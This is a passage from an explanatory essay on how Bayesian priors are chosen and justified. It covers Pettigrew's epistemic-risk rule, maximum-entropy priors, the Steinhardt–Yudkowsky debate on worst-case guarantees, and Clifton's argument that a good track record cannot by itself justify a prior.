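The philosopher Richard Pettigrew turned James's idea into a theory of priors in a 2022 book. He asks which prior a person should pick, before having any evidence, if accuracy is all that matters. With no probabilities yet, the person can't calculate expected accuracy and needs another decision rule. One candidate, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, gives a weight λ to the best case and 1 − λ to the worst. The weight expresses the person's attitude to epistemic risk, the risk of holding inaccurate beliefs.

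For a hypothesis that is either true or false, we can define the loss as the squared distance between its probability p and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false). The last two columns of the table show the weighted loss for a cautious person and a bold one.

| Probability p | Loss if true | Loss if false | Weighted loss, λ = 0.3 | Weighted loss, λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
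| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The cautious person does best with 0.5. For p above one half, the weighted loss is λ(1 − p)² + (1 − λ)p², which is lowest at p = λ. The bold person should therefore choose 0.8, or equally 0.2, since the rule treats the hypothesis and its negation alike. With more than two possibilities, Pettigrew uses a longer list of weights, from the best case to the worst. If the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a person may assign those three probabilities in any order.

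Pettigrew concludes that many priors are rational. People with different attitudes to risk may choose different ones, and even someone with a given bold attitude may choose among several. Once someone has a prior, they also expect less loss from it than from any other. For example, a person who gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.8 expects a loss of 0.16 from that probability, 0.25 from a probability of 0.5 and 0.52 from a probability of 0.2.

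This may be too permissive. The bold person is allowed to give a hypothesis a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, with no evidence for choosing between them. With λ close to 1, someone could start out almost certain of anything. Pettigrew accepts that rationality demands little, but readers who think strong beliefs need evidence will take this as a reason to reject the decision rule. The problem with the cautious choice is that it depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. If "the drug works" and "it doesn't" are the only two, each gets a probability of one half. Splitting the first into "works a little" and "works well" gives each of the three options a third, so the probability that the drug works rises to two thirds.

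The theory also applies less to statistical practice than it might seem to, because Pettigrew's priors come before all evidence, whereas the strong prior about the human sex ratio comes from centuries of birth records. Someone who started with a very cautious prior and studied those records would end up with a similarly narrow one.

### Is a prior a tool or a belief?

Objective Bayesians hold that, at least in principle, the available information should determine the prior, so two people with the same information should have the same prior. One of their methods, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes championed, is to choose the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out one that fits what is known.

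Suppose someone knows only that the rolls of a die average 4.5 in the long run, instead of the 3.5 of a fair die. The maximum-entropy distribution gives a one a probability of about 5% and a six about 35%, with each number about 1.45 times as likely as the one below it. If the loss for a forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, this distribution is also the minimax choice. The logarithms of its probabilities rise in equal steps, so its expected loss depends only on the average roll and is about 1.61 for every die that averages 4.5. Any other forecast would have a higher expected loss if the maximum-entropy distribution were true, so its worst-case expected loss is above 1.61.

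This gives maximum entropy a clear justification as a form of caution, but the result depends on the loss function and on how the analyst describes the problem. Applied to whole sequences of coin tosses, maximum entropy makes every sequence equally likely, which is the no-free-lunch assumption. After ten heads in a row, the next toss still has a 50% chance of heads. Under a flat prior on the coin's chance of heads, the probability is 11/12. Both priors look neutral, but only the flat prior on the coin's chance of heads allows learning from past tosses. Sterkenburg and Grünwald write that philosophers and statisticians long ago abandoned the uniform distribution as an objective expression of indifference.

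For subjective Bayesians, such as Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, a prior is what a person believes, and rationality requires only that the beliefs obey the rules of probability. On this view, an analyst can't widen a prior to improve the worst case, because people can't choose their beliefs on the grounds that holding them would be prudent.

*Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* describes an analyst who finds that a prior is inconsistent in a few specific situations. The analyst could fix this by giving each situation some extra probability, though Diaconis and Freedman showed that such a fix can destroy consistency elsewhere. A strict subjectivist would never change a prior just to remove an inconsistency. Discovering the inconsistency could at most show that the written prior wasn't what the analyst believed.

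One objection to subjectivism is that a conspiracy theorist's beliefs can obey the rules of probability. Subjectivists usually answer that people who see the same data will eventually agree. They will if their priors are consistent at the truth, but agreement can take longer than anyone has, and it never happens if one of them has ruled out the truth.

A more practical difficulty is that nobody has beliefs as detailed as a prior. Jewson points out that a prior consists of infinitely many probability statements, and that no one could elicit them all in the time available for a real problem. Even a subjectivist therefore has to choose part of the prior, such as its tails, by some standard other than belief. One reasonable standard is how well the method would perform if the prior were wrong.

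### Average cases and guarantees

In two essays, from 2012 and 2014, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt recommended Bayesian methods when a good prior is available and good average performance is enough, and frequentist methods when there is no good prior or the user needs a guarantee. He uses "frequentist" broadly, for methods that need no prior and offer guarantees that hold whatever the truth is.

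Steinhardt illustrates the difference with a game, played here with a hidden number from 1 to 10. A player may pass and score 0, or name a number, which loses 1 point if it is the hidden one and gains 1 point otherwise. With a flat prior, naming any number gains 0.8 points on average. A player who looks only at the worst case passes, because any number might be the hidden one. Steinhardt deliberately leaves out random choices. If they were allowed, a player who picked a number at random would also expect 0.8 points, whatever the hidden number was, and the two approaches would no longer conflict.

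His best example of a guarantee involves betting on horses with advice from n other people. The bettor starts by trusting everyone equally and gradually shifts weight away from those whose advice loses money. If each race's loss lies between 0 and 1, the bettor's average loss after T races exceeds the best adviser's by at most

√(ln n / 2T)

With a billion advisers and 1,000 races, that is about 0.10. The bound holds even if someone fixes the races to fool the bettor, so it doesn't depend on a prior over how horses perform.

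But it does need a good adviser. One reader objected that choosing whom to listen to takes the place of choosing a prior. If the bettor admits an adviser for every possible sequence of yes-or-no predictions, the number of advisers doubles with each race. The bound on average loss then stays at 0.59, which is useless because tossing a coin gives an average loss of 0.5. This is another form of the no-free-lunch problem. Steinhardt notes that when the loss is minus the logarithm of a probability, reweighting advisers is ordinary Bayesian updating.

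Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, replied that Bayesianism is an account of what good reasoning is, not a collection of algorithms, and that when a frequentist method works, a Bayesian explanation should exist for why it does. He would change his mind only if someone refuted the main theorems in favour of Bayesianism, including the Dutch book and complete class theorems, and offered an alternative that survived the same scrutiny. Steinhardt answered that matching reality matters more than being immune to a contrived set of bets, and that the complete class theorem leaves the choice of prior open.

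Yudkowsky also complained that worst-case analysis often assumes an opponent who can predict everything about a player except the player's random choices. Steinhardt defended this as a fair idealisation, because people can keep random numbers secret much more easily than the rest of their strategy. Another reader pointed out that in the worst conceivable world every action ends in disaster, so the worst case gives no reason to prefer any action. Anyone who uses a worst-case rule must first decide which worlds to take seriously, which takes some of the same judgement as choosing a prior.

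The two sides were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky was asking what an ideal reasoner would believe, and Steinhardt was asking which method to run on today's computers. Steinhardt agreed with a reader's suggestion that both kinds of method are useful to the extent that they approximate an ideal nobody can calculate.

### Can good performance justify a prior?

Steinhardt's advice assumes that people should judge methods by how well they perform. In a later post, Jesse Clifton and a co-author, both AI safety researchers, argue that good performance can't by itself justify a way of forming beliefs. They consider several meanings of "performing well."

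It might mean avoiding choices that are certain to turn out worse than an available alternative. But that only requires people to act as if they had some prior, without specifying which. It might instead mean doing well in the long run, as the horse bettor does. Results about long-run performance assume many attempts and visible outcomes. Clifton and a co-author are interested in questions such as whether a measure will prevent an AI catastrophe, where there may be no second attempt and people can observe only indirect signs of success.

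The most natural meaning is a good track record, but a record is useful only if whatever made the method work before will still operate in the next case. Relying on the record alone to show that it will is circular. Clifton and a co-author conclude that people must at some point rely on principles they find compelling in themselves, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses. Where those principles don't determine an answer, the two prefer to suspend judgement and work with a range of probabilities.

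This seems logically right, and statisticians face a version of it whenever they assume that a new case is exchangeable with the old ones. It matters more the less the new case resembles past ones. Readers can check a prior drawn from thousands of clinical trials against the results of each new trial. They have no such check for a one-off event with no close precedent, so a strong prior about it expresses little more than the judgement of the person who chose it.
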